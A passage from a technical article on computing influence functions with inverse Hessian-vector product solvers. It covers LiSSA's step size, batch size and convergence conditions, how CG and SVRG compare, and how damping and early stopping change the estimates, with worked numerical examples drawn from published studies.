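Agarwal and colleagues used this estimator to build an optimiser for convex problems such as logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. It runs an ordinary gradient method until it is near the minimum, then takes approximate Newton steps. For each Newton step, it computes the exact gradient of the mean loss and runs the sampled recursion for S₂ iterations, starting from that gradient. It repeats the recursion S₁ times with new samples and averages the results. A larger S₂ includes more of the series in the estimate, and a larger S₁ reduces the random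 error. "Linear time" means linear in the number of parameters, because in a generalised linear model, multiplying one example's second-derivative matrix by a vector takes only an inner product and a rescaling of the input.

They proved that each Newton step at least halves the distance to the minimum, with high probability, when S₂ is at least 2κ ln(4κ) and S₁ is of order κ² times a logarithm. Here κ stands for two slightly different condition numbers, both based on the curvature of single examples. For κ = 100, the required depth S₂ is about 1,200 and the number of repeats S₁ is in the tens of thousands. In their experiments, a small constant S₁, often 1, was enough. They also found that accelerated gradient methods beat LiSSA when the condition number was quite large.

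Halving the distance is enough for an optimiser because the next Newton step starts from a new exact gradient. An influence calculation has no later step to correct the remaining error, so the proof does not show that the same settings give an accurate estimate.

Koh and Liang dropped the Newton loop and the initial gradient phase, keeping only the inner sampled recursion, with t steps and r averaged repeats. They started it from the gradient of the test loss. They also replaced the shortcut for generalised linear models with Pearlmutter's general method for HVPs, which made the recursion usable on neural networks. For one test example, computing the influence of all n training examples takes time proportional to np + rtp, where np covers the n training gradients. On MNIST they set r = 10 and t = 5,000, which gives 50,000 samples, fewer than the number of training images. For non-convex models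 they suggested sampling a minibatch at each step to stabilise the recursion.

### Step size and rescaling

The original algorithm assumes that the second-derivative matrix of every single example has eigenvalues of at most 1. Neural networks rarely satisfy this, so practitioners multiply the matrix by a small step size η. With damping included, the recursion becomes

u ← v + (I − η(H̃ + λI))u,

where H̃ is the Hessian, or more often the Gauss-Newton Hessian, of the current sample. Koh and Liang treated the scaling as a hyperparameter and tuned it until the series converged.

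The recursion now converges to the IHVP divided by η, or (H + λI)⁻¹v/η, because u stops changing on average when η(H + λI)u = v. Zhu and Cangelosi give this limit, as does *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025). Multiplying the final result by η recovers the IHVP. In the two-direction system with η = 0.5 and no damping, the recursion converges to (2, 20), and multiplying by 0.5 gives (1, 10). Code that uses a "scale" parameter equal to 1/η divides the result by that parameter instead.

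Forgetting this step is easy to miss because it doesn't change the ranking of the training examples or any correlation between the predicted and true changes in loss. With η = 0.003, though, every predicted change comes out 333 times too large. *IF-CPS* (2026), which applies influence functions to control systems, avoids the problem by putting η inside the series. The recursion starts from ηv and adds ηv at each step, so it needs no final rescaling. For this version, the paper bounds the error in the influence after R steps by a constant times (1 − λ/λmax)ᴿ, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the damped matrix. The bound covers the error from cutting off the series but not the sampling error.

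A negative eigenvalue makes the recursion diverge, but the divergence can be too slow to notice. Suppose an eigenvalue of −0.05 remains after damping. With η = 1, the series terms along its eigenvector grow by a factor of 1.05 per step, or 131-fold in 100 steps. With η = 0.003, they grow by a factor of 1.00015 per step, or only 2% in 150 steps. The run then looks stable, but the component it returns along that eigenvector has the wrong sign, because the exact solution divides by −0.05. Using the Gauss-Newton Hessian with damping rules out negative eigenvalues.

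Some implementations stop when u barely changes from one step to the next. In *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025), for example, the recursion ends when the change falls below a threshold or after 10,000 iterations. The change in u is the residual of the scaled system, v minus the scaled matrix times u, so a threshold on it has the same weakness as the residual test for CG. After ten iterations on the two-direction system, the change is 0.31 but the error is 3.1.

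### LiSSA as stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on φ(u) = ½uᵀHu − vᵀu, the function that CG minimises, replaces H with a sample and takes the step

u ← u − η(H̃u − v) = ηv + (I − ηH̃)u.

This is the LiSSA recursion with every vector multiplied by η. Agarwal and colleagues described their method as partial stochastic gradient descent (SGD), because it samples the matrix but uses the exact v. Fisher and colleagues proved by induction that LiSSA and SGD produce identical sequences if they start from the same point and draw the same examples. After rescaling, LiSSA usually starts at ηv, which SGD reaches in one step from zero.

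Like SGD with a fixed step size, a LiSSA run therefore does not converge to the exact solution u*. At u*, the average step is zero, but an individual step, η(v − H̃u*), generally is not. The guesses keep fluctuating around u*, and taking more steps does not reduce the fluctuation. Averaging r independent runs divides the variance by r but does not change the error from stopping the series early. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) calls a single run "stochastic Neumann series iterations" and describes LiSSA as an average over several of them.

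### How much accuracy the data justify

Fisher and colleagues compared CG, SGD and stochastic variance-reduced gradient (SVRG) by the number of single-example HVPs each needs to reach a squared error of ε, with the error weighted by H. SVRG periodically computes a full HVP at a reference point. At each step in between, it draws one example and corrects the full result by the difference between that example's HVPs at the current guess and at the reference point. As both points approach the solution, this difference goes to zero, and so does the sampling noise.

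The table below gives their bounds without constants and logarithmic factors. The solver error is the distance from the exact solution for the given training set. The total error is the distance from the influence function of the population the training examples come from. κ is the largest curvature of any single example divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, σ² measures the sampling noise, and d is the effective dimension of the statistical model.

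| Method | HVPs for a solver error of ε | HVPs for a total error of ε |
|---|---|---|
| CG | n√κ | κ^(3/2) d²/ε |
| SGD (LiSSA) | σ²/ε + κ | σ²/ε + κ |
| SVRG | n + κ | κ + κd²/ε |
| Accelerated SVRG | n + √(nκ) | κd/√ε + κd²/ε |

With a million training examples and κ = 10,000, the solver bound is about 100 million HVPs for CG and about 1 million for SVRG. The bound for SGD does not depend on n but grows in proportion to 1/ε, so SVRG is much faster when the solution has to be very accurate.

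The solvers compare differently on total error, which Fisher and colleagues bound by eight times the solver error plus a statistical error that shrinks roughly like 1/n. Once the solver error is well below the statistical error, further HVPs barely reduce the total. Reducing the total error to ε requires a training set of size proportional to 1/ε, and since SVRG has to pass through all of it, its advantage over SGD shrinks to a constant factor. CG's bound is worse than SVRG's by a factor of about √κ.

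They tested this on two small language models, BART-base for answering questions and DistilGPT-2 for continuing text, fine-tuned on at most 5,000 and 2,000 examples respectively. The population influence is not available for such models, so they used 100 passes of SVRG on the largest training set as the reference. SGD and SVRG had about the same error, and CG had a similar error with a large budget. On the larger data sets, SGD gave a reasonable estimate before completing one pass. In question answering, the error fell tenfold as the training set grew from 40 to 300 examples, but in text continuation it hardly changed. The theory covers only generalised linear models. The Hessians of both networks had negative eigenvalues, so they added damping.

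The argument for a rough solution also depends on what the estimate is for. Leave-one-out retraining uses one particular training set, so the Hessian of that set is the right matrix for predicting the result, and the statistical error is irrelevant. The bound on the total error is then no reason to stop the solver early.

### How an unbiased iteration can diverge

The recursion can fail even when η satisfies the condition above, because that condition concerns only the average matrix. For example, in a model with one parameter, H = 1 and v = 1, the answer is 1. If one training example in a hundred has a curvature of 100 and the others have none, the mean curvature is 1, which matches H.

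With η = 0.5 and no damping, a step that draws an ordinary example adds 0.5 to u. A step that draws the rare example changes u to −49u + 0.5. If a run starts from zero and first draws 100 ordinary examples, u reaches 50. One draw of the rare example then changes u to about −2,450. After another 100 ordinary draws and one rare draw, u is above 117,000.

Yet the mean over all possible runs converges to 1, and its distance from 1 halves at every step. Each step multiplies the existing error by 1 with probability 0.99 and by −49 with probability 0.01, and adds some new noise. The mean of this factor is 0.5, but the mean of its square is

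0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 49² = 25.

The expected squared error therefore grows about 25-fold per step. The mean is still correct because huge positive and negative errors in rare runs cancel out. Averaging ten runs does not help, because it reduces the expected squared error tenfold, and the next step increases it about 25-fold.

Larger batches do help. If H̃ is the average over a batch of b examples, its variance is 99/b, and the factor for the squared error becomes

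(1 − 0.5)² + 0.5² × 99/b = 0.25 + 24.75/b.

This is below 1 only when b exceeds 33. A budget of 100 examples per step could go into ten parallel runs with batches of 10 or into one run with a batch of 100. The factor is 2.7 for the ten runs, which diverge, and 0.5 for the single run, which converges. Even with a batch of 100, u fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Averaging is useful only when the runs converge, and averaging ten runs with batches of 100 reduces the standard deviation to 0.22.

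The other remedy is a smaller step size. With η = 0.01, the rare example no longer causes an overshoot, since η times its curvature is 1. Even sampling one example per step then gives a factor of 0.99, so the recursion converges, although it needs far more steps. The original algorithm avoids the overshoot because Agarwal and colleagues assume that no single example has an eigenvalue above 1. Practitioners lose this protection if they tune η to the average matrix instead.

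### Rules for the step size, batch and number of steps

Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, turned this into a general theorem. Their H is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. If η is below 1/(λmax + λ), where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of H, the mean of the recursion converges to the solution, and its error shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − ηλ per step. The expected squared error converges if, in addition,

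(I − η(H + λI))² + η²(E[H̃²] − H²) ≤ (1 − δ)I

for some δ between 0 and 1. The inequality means that no eigenvalue of the left side exceeds 1 − δ. In the one-parameter example, the left side is the factor 0.25 + 24.75/b.

Checking this condition directly would require the matrix E[H̃²], so they replaced it with a simpler one. With the cross-entropy loss, H is the mean of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss on a training input with a label drawn from the model's own predictions. The square of ggᵀ is ‖g‖²ggᵀ, and the mean of ‖g‖² is the trace of H, written Tr(H), which is the sum of its eigenvalues. If all these gradients have similar lengths, the mean of the squared matrices is roughly Tr(H) times H. They therefore assume that

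E[H̃²] − H² ≤ (C/b) Tr(H) H

for a constant C "moderately larger than 1", such as 2. Three rules follow:

- step size: η = 1/(λmax + λ)
- batch size: at least C·Tr(H)/λmax
- number of steps: T of order 1/(ηλ)

For language models, the batch size is the number of tokens, not sequences. The assumption then also requires the gradients of different tokens in a sequence to be mostly uncorrelated.

The batch rule is close to the best possible under this assumption. Klochkov and Liu constructed a logistic regression problem with C = 1 in which the mean converges but the expected squared error goes to infinity whenever the batch is slightly smaller than Tr(H)/λmax.

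The rule's safety in practice depends on C, which is large when a few examples have much longer gradients than the rest. The one-parameter example has C = 99. Its trace equals its largest eigenvalue, so the rule with C = 2 gives a batch size of 2, but the recommended step size of 1 requires a batch size of more than 99. For ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the language model OPT 1.3B, Klochkov and Liu compared the traces of the two sides of their assumption at four batch sizes. The gap shrank in inverse proportion to the batch size, as it should. But a trace sums over all directions, so this comparison could miss a violation in a few of them.

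Their error bound has two parts. The convergence error shrinks with every step, and the sampling error depends on the batch size but not on the number of steps. The simplified bound that accompanies the three rules makes the sampling error proportional to η²Tr(H)/b, but this appears to leave out a factor of 1/δ. The general theorem divides the sampling error by δ, which is about 2ηλ under the recommended settings. For ResNet-18, the missing factor is about 28 with λ = 5 and about 13,500 with λ = 0.01. Less damping can therefore require larger batches or more averaging, as well as more steps.

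### Estimating the trace and the largest eigenvalue

Both quantities can be estimated from HVPs. To estimate the trace, Klochkov and Liu drew a random vector g whose p entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1/p, so that gᵀH̃g has mean Tr(H)/p. They averaged 1,600 such values for each model.

To estimate λmax, they compress H into a much smaller matrix ΦHΦᵀ, where Φ is a random matrix with d rows and p columns. They then compute its eigenvalues with standard software. Each row of Φ takes one HVP, and they suggest d = 5,000. Random compression shifts the eigenvalues upwards, so they subtract a correction based on the trace. Each row of Φ is as large as the model, so they generate the entries from a stored random seed whenever they need them.

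They also avoid differentiating twice. To multiply G by u, they run the model with its parameters shifted slightly along u, then slightly against it, and use the difference in outputs in place of Ju. Each product takes three forward passes and one backward pass. Their code uses this method to run LiSSA on models with 7 billion parameters on four A100 GPUs.

### Checking the recommended settings

The table below gives their estimates and recommendations, which assume C = 2 and λ = 5, with T = 2/(ηλ). The ResNets are image classifiers measured on ImageNet, and the other three are language models measured on web text. Two columns are new: the batch size recalculated from the formula, and the number of steps for λ = 0.01 with the published η.

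| Model | Parameters | Tr(H)/p | λmax | η | Batch, published | Batch, from formula | T, λ = 5 | T, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11M | 1.32 × 10⁻³ | 270 | 0.003 | 100 | 108 | 150 | 67,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 25M | 8.17 × 10⁻⁴ | 470 | 0.002 | 5 | 87 | 200 | 100,000 |
| OPT | 1.3B | 9.28 × 10⁻⁶ | 780 | 0.001 | 30 | 31 | 500 | 200,000 |
| Llama-1 | 7B | 5.69 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 400,000 |
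| Mistral | 7B | 8.18 × 10⁻⁵ | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 | 204 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |

Apart from rounding, the formula reproduces the published batch size for all five models except ResNet-50. ResNet-50's trace is about 20,400, and twice that divided by 470 is 87, or closer to 90 with a more exact parameter count. The published value is 5, about 17 times too small. It may be a misprint, but Klochkov and Liu say they used the table's settings in their own ResNet-50 runs. Following the rule would mean using a batch of about 90.

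One step size reported for OPT is also hard to reconcile with the estimated largest eigenvalue of 780. In a separate experiment with λ = 5, they report using η = 0.003, three times the value in the table. The product of η and the damped eigenvalue would then be about 2.4, which is too large for the series to converge.

For the language models, all the recommended batches are smaller than a typical sequence, so one sequence per step satisfies the rule. These are minimum sizes for convergence, and a larger batch still reduces the sampling error.

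The number of steps depends heavily on λ. Klochkov and Liu chose λ = 5 for demonstration, and conclude that LiSSA is feasible for large models if the damping is large enough. For ResNet-18, the table's 150 steps use 15,000 images, about 1% of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 for a small convolutional network. With that value, ResNet-18 would need about 67,000 steps, or about 54,000 without the rounding in η. At 100 images per step, the larger figure is about five passes through ImageNet for a single IHVP.

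CG's worst-case bound for the same largest eigenvalue was 28 passes with λ = 5 and 620 with λ = 0.01. These figures are for a different level of accuracy than LiSSA's, which accounts for at least some of LiSSA's apparent saving in computation. The CG bound reduces the weighted error to a thousandth of its initial value. After T = 2/(ηλ) steps, LiSSA still has about 14% of its initial error (e⁻²) in directions where H has almost no curvature, and it has sampling error as well. Reducing the 14% to 1% takes 2.3T steps in total, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 3.5T.

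Klochkov and Liu tested the effect of batch size by running LiSSA on ResNet-18 for 1,000 steps with batches of 200, 100 and 10. For the batch size of 10, they averaged ten independent runs to use as much data as the batch size of 100. They computed the influence on 500 test images throughout and measured how strongly the values at different steps correlated. The correlation approached 1 faster with batches of 100 and 200 than with the averaged batches of 10. Using the same data in larger batches thus worked better than averaging more runs, as in the one-parameter example. The runs with batches of 10 did not visibly diverge, so the recommended minimum batch size may be higher than this model needs. Correlation does not depend on the values' overall scale, so it can reach 1 while they are still too small.

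## What damping changes in the estimate

The damping term λ changes both the exact solution and how quickly the solver reaches it. Adding λ to every eigenvalue makes a singular matrix invertible, can lift negative eigenvalues above zero, and lowers the condition number, so both solvers need fewer steps when λ is larger. Unlike the error from a loose CG tolerance, the change in the solution remains however long the solver runs. Two fully converged runs, one with λ = 5 and one with λ = 0.01, give different estimates of the effect of removing the same training example.

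### Sharp and flat directions

Adding λI to H adds λ to each eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. If v has a component c along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, the solution's component along it is c/(μ + λ) instead of c/μ. Damping therefore multiplies that component by μ/(μ + λ). This factor is close to 1 when μ is much larger than λ, one half when they are equal, and close to 0 when μ is much smaller.

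In the system with H = diag(1, 0.1) and v = (1, 1), a damping term of 0.1 changes the solution from (1, 10) to (0.91, 5). Damping shrinks the component in the sharp direction by 9% and the one in the flat direction by half.

| λ | Sharp component | Flat component | Flat divided by sharp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 9.09 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.8 |
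| 10 | 0.091 | 0.099 | 1.1 |

Damping can also reverse the ranking of training examples by influence. Suppose one example has the gradient (1, 0) and another has (0, 0.15). Their inner products with the undamped solution are 1 and 1.5, so the second has the larger influence. With λ = 0.1, the inner products are 0.91 and 0.75, so the first has the larger influence.

When λ is far larger than every eigenvalue, H + λI is nearly λI, and the estimated change in test loss approaches

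∇L(test)ᵀ∇L(z) / (nλ).

This is the inner product of the two gradients, scaled by a constant. The curvature no longer affects the result, so a user could get the same ranking without computing an IHVP.

As λ shrinks, the flattest directions dominate the solution. Its component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is c/λ, which grows without bound. The influence estimate can still stay finite. If G has a zero eigenvalue, moving the parameters along that eigenvector changes no training example's loss to first order, so the gradient of a training example has no component there, and the growing part of the solution adds nothing to their inner product. This reasoning does not cover eigenvalues that are tiny but not zero, or directions that look flat only because the solver used a subsample of the data.

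### What the inverse adds to a gradient product

Large models fall between the two limits. Klochkov and Liu describe the effect of damping by multiplying the IHVP by λ, so that the gradient's component in a direction with eigenvalue μ is multiplied by λ/(μ + λ). This factor is close to 1 in flat directions and close to 0 in sharp ones. For ResNet-18, whose largest eigenvalue is about 270, it is 0.018 in the sharpest direction when λ = 5. Klochkov and Liu note that this is the opposite of principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance and discards the others.

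By their trace estimates, the eigenvalues of G for the language model OPT 1.3B add up to about 12,000. None is negative, so at most 2,400 of the 1.3 billion can exceed 5. With λ = 5, the IHVP is therefore a rescaled copy of the gradient in which at most 2,400 directions lose more than half their weight. This reduction can still matter a great deal, because gradients tend to have their largest components in the directions with large eigenvalues.

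Klochkov and Liu ran an experiment on OPT 1.3B to see what this reweighting does. The language model Claude 3 Opus generated ten sentences about historical or scientific facts, such as Neil Armstrong's walk on the Moon, and a paraphrase of each. For every pair among the 20 sentences, Klochkov and Liu computed the cosine similarity of the two gradients. They then repeated the calculation with (G + λI)⁻¹ between the gradients, normalised so that each sentence had a similarity of 1 with itself.

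Unrelated sentences generally looked more alike without the inverse than with it. With it, a sentence and its paraphrase were consistently more similar than two unrelated sentences. Klochkov and Liu suggest that the sharp directions represent what most sentences have in common, such as grammar and sentence structure, while the flat ones represent specific content. They compare the inverse to TF-IDF, a text-search method that gives less weight to words found in many documents, and show that influence functions reduce to a form of TF-IDF for a model that ignores word order.

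The paper offers that interpretation only as plausible, and twenty sentences and one model are not enough to establish it. The experiment shows that the inverse changes which texts count as similar. Because it involved no retraining, it does not show that the inverse improves predictions of the effect of removing a training example. This is also the run whose step size looked too large for LiSSA to converge.

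### Too little damping can be worse than none

If H has an eigenvalue of −0.02, the undamped inverse multiplies the component of v along its eigenvector by −50. Adding λ = 0.01 raises the eigenvalue to −0.01, which makes the factor −100. With λ = 0.02 the damped matrix is singular, and with λ = 0.03 the factor is +100. The factor is smaller in size than without damping only when λ exceeds 0.04.

The damping term λ has to exceed the magnitude of the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue by a comfortable margin, but that eigenvalue is usually unknown. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 for a convolutional network whose Hessian was not positive definite. The damped matrix is then positive definite only if every eigenvalue of the Hessian is above −0.01. Klochkov and Liu note that the negative eigenvalues found in practice are not necessarily small in magnitude.

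For a small model, one can compute every eigenvalue of the damped Hessian to check that none is negative. The full-matrix routine in torch-influence, the library that accompanies the paper by Bae and colleagues, has an option that does this and raises an error if any is negative (*Source code for torch_influence.modules*). This check is not possible for larger models because the matrix does not fit in memory.

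CG and LiSSA fail in different ways when a negative eigenvalue remains. Each CG step moves the guess to the point where φ is level along the search direction d. If the curvature dᵀHd is negative, that point is a maximum along d. Suppose the damped matrix is diag(1, −0.01) and v = (1, 1). The first step gives (2.02, 2.02), where φ = −2.02. In the second step dᵀHd is negative, the step length is −49.5, and CG lands on (1, −100), where φ = 49.5. This point solves the equations, but CG has increased φ to reach it. If dᵀHd is zero, as in the first step for diag(1, −1), the step length formula divides by zero.

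Each CG step already computes dᵀHd, so checking its sign takes almost no extra computation. If the value is negative, λ is too small. Even if every value in a short run is positive, λ may be too small, since the run may not have explored the directions with negative curvature.

On the same system, LiSSA slowly diverges with the wrong sign, so its answer depends mainly on when the run stops. Along the eigenvector with eigenvalue −0.01, the rescaled result after T steps is, on average,

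((1 + 0.01η)ᵀ − 1) / 0.01,

where the superscript is the number of steps. With η = 0.003, this is 16 after 5,000 steps and 348 after 50,000. The exact solution is −100.

Neither solver predicts the result of retraining here. The exact solution describes how a saddle point moves as the example's weight decreases, but training does not normally settle at one.

Replacing H with G removes the problem, but λ still has to be chosen, and the replacement can change the answer even where H has no negative eigenvalue. In the two-parameter network with output ab and target 1, at the partly trained point a = 1, b = 0.5, H is diag(0.25, 1) and the gradient is (−0.25, −0.5). Multiplying the gradient by H⁻¹ gives (−1, −0.5), so a moves twice as far as b. G has eigenvalues 1.25 and 0, and multiplying by (G + λI)⁻¹ with very small λ gives about (−0.2, −0.4), so a moves half as far as b.

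### A penalty for leaving the trained parameters

A damped estimate is also a prediction about a modified form of retraining. Add a penalty on the distance from the trained parameters to the objective used in the original derivation:

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖².

At ε = 0 the minimiser is still θ̂, because the penalty and its gradient are both zero there. For any other ε, the minimiser θ(ε) satisfies

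∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) + λ(θ(ε) − θ̂) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and setting ε = 0 gives

(H + λI)(dθ/dε) + ∇L(z) = 0,

which is the damped linear system. The damped influence function is therefore the exact derivative for retraining that starts at θ̂ and penalises every move away from it. Bae and colleagues call θ(ε) the proximal response function. They call the difference between retraining from θ̂ with and without the penalty the proximity gap.

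In the example with the training data 1, 2, 3 and 10, removing the 10 changes the parameter from 4 to 2. With a penalty of strength λ = 1, retraining gives 3.14, a change of −0.86. The damped influence estimate is ¼ × (−6)/(1 + 1) = −0.75, which is close to the penalised change but far from the true change of −2.

In this example, the ratio of the damped estimate to the penalised change is (¾ + λ)/(1 + λ), which approaches 1 as λ grows. Heavier damping therefore brings the estimate closer to the result of penalised retraining, but it moves both further from the result of ordinary retraining. When λ is large, a close match with penalised retraining is weak evidence that the estimate also matches ordinary retraining.

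Weight decay adds the penalty (w/2)‖θ‖² to the training loss. This pulls the parameters towards zero, so it affects θ̂, and H already includes it. The damping term in Koh and Liang's formula instead penalises distance from the trained parameters, although they say that damping "corresponds to adding L2 regularization on θ". Weight decay and damping are easy to confuse because both add a constant to every eigenvalue.

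Weight decay reduces both the estimate and the actual change from retraining, whereas damping reduces only the estimate. For the same four numbers, with weight decay of strength w = 1 and no damping, θ̂ is 2, H is 2, and the gradient of the loss on the 10 is −6. The influence estimate is −0.75, and retraining without the 10 changes the parameter by −1. With λ = 1 and no weight decay, the damped matrix is also 2 and the gradient is also −6, so the estimate is still −0.75, but retraining changes the parameter by −2.

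Some training code applies weight decay in the optimiser instead of the loss, so an HVP of the loss leaves it out. For plain gradient descent, adding the weight decay coefficient w to the damping λ restores the missing curvature. This part of λ does not distort the estimate, because it reflects how the model was trained.

### Stopping early also damps the estimate

After T steps, LiSSA's rescaled result along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ is, on average, the component of v times

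(1 − (1 − η(μ + λ))ᵀ) / (μ + λ),

where the superscript is again the number of steps. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* approximates this by 1/(μ + λ + 1/(ηT)). Stopping after T steps thus acts roughly like adding 1/(ηT) to the damping term.

The table below compares the two for a run with no explicit damping, η = 0.01 and T = 1,000, so 1/(ηT) is 0.1. Each entry is the share of the exact undamped solution that remains, ignoring LiSSA's sampling noise.

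| Eigenvalue | LiSSA after 1,000 steps | Exact solution with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 67% |
| 1 | 100% | 91% |
| 10 | 100% | 99% |

Damping and early stopping have nearly the same effect in very flat and very sharp directions. In between, early stopping keeps more of the solution, by at most about 30%.

The same effect occurs in ordinary training. Bae and colleagues, citing Vicol and colleagues (2022) among others, note that stopping gradient descent early on a quadratic objective is similar to L2 regularisation. LiSSA is stochastic gradient descent on a quadratic, so a short run estimates the effect of removing the example and then training for a limited number of steps from θ̂.

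This hidden damping can be much larger than the stated λ. For ResNet-18 with λ = 5, Klochkov and Liu use η = 0.003 and T = 150, which give 1/(ηT) = 2.2. Lowering λ to 0.01 and keeping the other settings would still leave an effective damping term of about 2.2. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses default LiSSA settings of λ = 0.001, a scale of 5 (so η = 0.2) and 1,000 steps. The hidden damping is then 0.005, five times the stated value, so lowering λ further would change little.

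An experiment in *Better Training Data Attribution* suggests that the directions lost to early stopping can be important. It used networks trained on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images, with λ = 0.0001. At each stage of the solver's run, the experimenters kept only the part of the solution that lay in directions with eigenvalues above a threshold, and they varied that threshold from 0.1 down to 0.00001. They took the directions from EK-FAC because computing the exact eigenvectors was infeasible.

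Discarding the flat directions substantially lowered the linear datamodeling score (LDS). This score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs on a test example, measured across models retrained on many random subsets of the data. The score also kept rising after the sharp directions had converged, as the solver made progress in flatter ones.

Stopping CG early also suppresses flat directions, but no value of λ reproduces the result, because early stopping can make a component too large and damping never does. In the two-direction system, where the solution is (1, 10), one CG step gives (1.82, 1.82), which is 182% of the sharp component and 18% of the flat one. The polynomial CG uses also depends on v, so the same number of steps can implicitly damp two test examples by different amounts. LiSSA's average result avoids this because it applies the same matrix to every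 v.

Software can also add its own damping. Example code for curvlinops, a library for working with curvature matrices, sets the parameter eps to zero so that the CG routine adds no internal damping.

### The units of λ

The effect of a given λ depends on how the code scales the loss. Summing the loss over n examples instead of averaging it multiplies every eigenvalue by n, so λ must also be n times larger to have the same effect. For Koh and Liang's 55,000 MNIST images, λ = 0.01 with the mean loss corresponds to 550 with the summed loss. In language models, the loss can also be summed or averaged over the tokens in each sequence, and with 512 tokens per sequence, summing instead of averaging multiplies the eigenvalues by 512.

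The effect of damping also depends on how the parameters are scaled. In a network with ReLU activations, dividing one layer's weights by 10 and multiplying the next layer's by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged (ignoring biases), but makes the curvature 100 times larger in the first layer and 100 times smaller in the second. The same λ then damps the first layer much less and the second much more.

Implementations of LiSSA can also define the damping argument differently. The torch-influence code adds damping × u to the HVP and then divides the sum by the scale, so its damping argument equals λ, as it does in its CG routine. Suppose a program instead divides only the HVP by the scale and subtracts damping × u separately:

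u ← v + u − Hu/scale − damping × u.

This recursion solves a system in which λ equals damping × scale. With a damping argument of 0.01 and a scale of 25, λ is 0.25. Copying the damping argument from one kind of program to the other changes the estimate without warning.

These differences make published values hard to compare. Wang and colleagues use a default λ of 0.00001 for direct inversion on the last layer, 0.001 for LiSSA and 0.01 for CG, while Klochkov and Liu used 5. A λ of 5 is 1.9% of the largest eigenvalue they estimated for ResNet-18 but 0.09% of the one for Mistral. A λ of 0.01 in a model whose largest eigenvalue is 0.5 would be about as strong, relative to that eigenvalue, as a λ of 5 is in ResNet-18.

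### Choosing λ

Choosing λ by comparing the predictions for several values with the results of retraining defeats the purpose of the estimate, which is to avoid retraining. Wang and colleagues measured how much the choice of λ matters and then looked for a rule that sets it without retraining.

They tested influence functions with direct inversion, CG and LiSSA, along with three related attribution methods, TracIn, TRAK and LoGra. The models were a small network trained on MNIST, a ResNet-9 trained on a two-class image set, and GPT-2 trained on the WikiText-2 text data set. They varied one or two settings at a time, kept the others at their defaults, and computed the LDS from 50 retrained models. In one comparison, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of influence functions computed with CG. The best settings differed between models and data sets.

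This seems to conflict with the finding that flat directions improve the score, since a larger λ suppresses them. Solver error could explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues ran ten CG steps by default with no convergence test, which may be far too few when λ is 0.0001. A larger λ makes the system easier to solve, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from a more accurate solution and how much from a better target.

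TRAK and LoGra, which project the gradients onto fewer dimensions before inverting a matrix, became more sensitive to the damping strength λ as the number of dimensions grew. Earlier work had found that TRAK's score could fall when it kept more dimensions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to insufficient damping, because more dimensions gave a better score when λ was well chosen.

The LDS typically rose with λ, peaked and then fell. Wang and colleagues studied influence functions that replace H with the empirical Fisher matrix F, the mean of ∇L(zᵢ)∇L(zᵢ)ᵀ over the training set. They proved that a version of the LDS that uses ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation increases with λ over some range starting at zero. The result holds with high probability over the choice of test example, under technical assumptions that they say are not always strictly true.

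Their rule is based on a quantity ξ. Let cᵢ be the component of the test output's gradient along the eigenvector of F with eigenvalue μᵢ, and define

tₖ = Σᵢ μᵢcᵢ² / (μᵢ + λ)ᵏ and ξ = t₂ / √(t₁t₃).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, ξ is at most 1, with equality only if the damped inverse scales all the contributing directions by the same factor. As λ grows, the factors become more alike and ξ approaches 1, so ξ indicates how close the estimate is to a plain gradient product.

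The rule is to choose the λ for which ξ, averaged over a set of test examples, is closest to 0.5. Wang and colleagues found that this threshold worked well in practice, and that 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well because ξ changes steeply in that range. The theory gives a different threshold, below which the score is still rising, but computing it would require retraining.

The rule was tested in six settings: two with logistic regression on MNIST, two with a small network on MNIST, one with ResNet-9 and one with a music-generating transformer. The chosen λ generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping, and often came close to the best value in the sweep. Setting λ to a fixed quantile of F's eigenvalues, such as the median, did not work consistently for any of the five quantiles tried.

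These tests used the empirical Fisher matrix and TRAK, not CG or LiSSA. With an iterative solver, computing ξ takes two IHVPs for each test example and each candidate λ, because t₃ requires applying the damped inverse twice. Variants of CG can reduce this work by using the same HVPs to solve for several values of λ, because adding λI to H does not change the space spanned by v, Hv, H²v and so on.

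The LDS is also an imperfect guide to the best λ for leave-one-out retraining. It measures the effect of leaving out many examples at once, and it is a rank correlation, so it doesn't measure the size of the predicted changes. Increasing λ can improve the ranking while making every predicted change too small.

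## When the estimate matches retraining in convex models

Linear and logistic regression have convex losses, which makes them a good test of the influence estimate itself. If such a model is small and its Hessian is positive definite, it needs no damping, and CG can solve the system almost exactly. Any disagreement with retraining then comes from extrapolating linearly from ε = 0 to ε = −1/n.

### What the estimate requires

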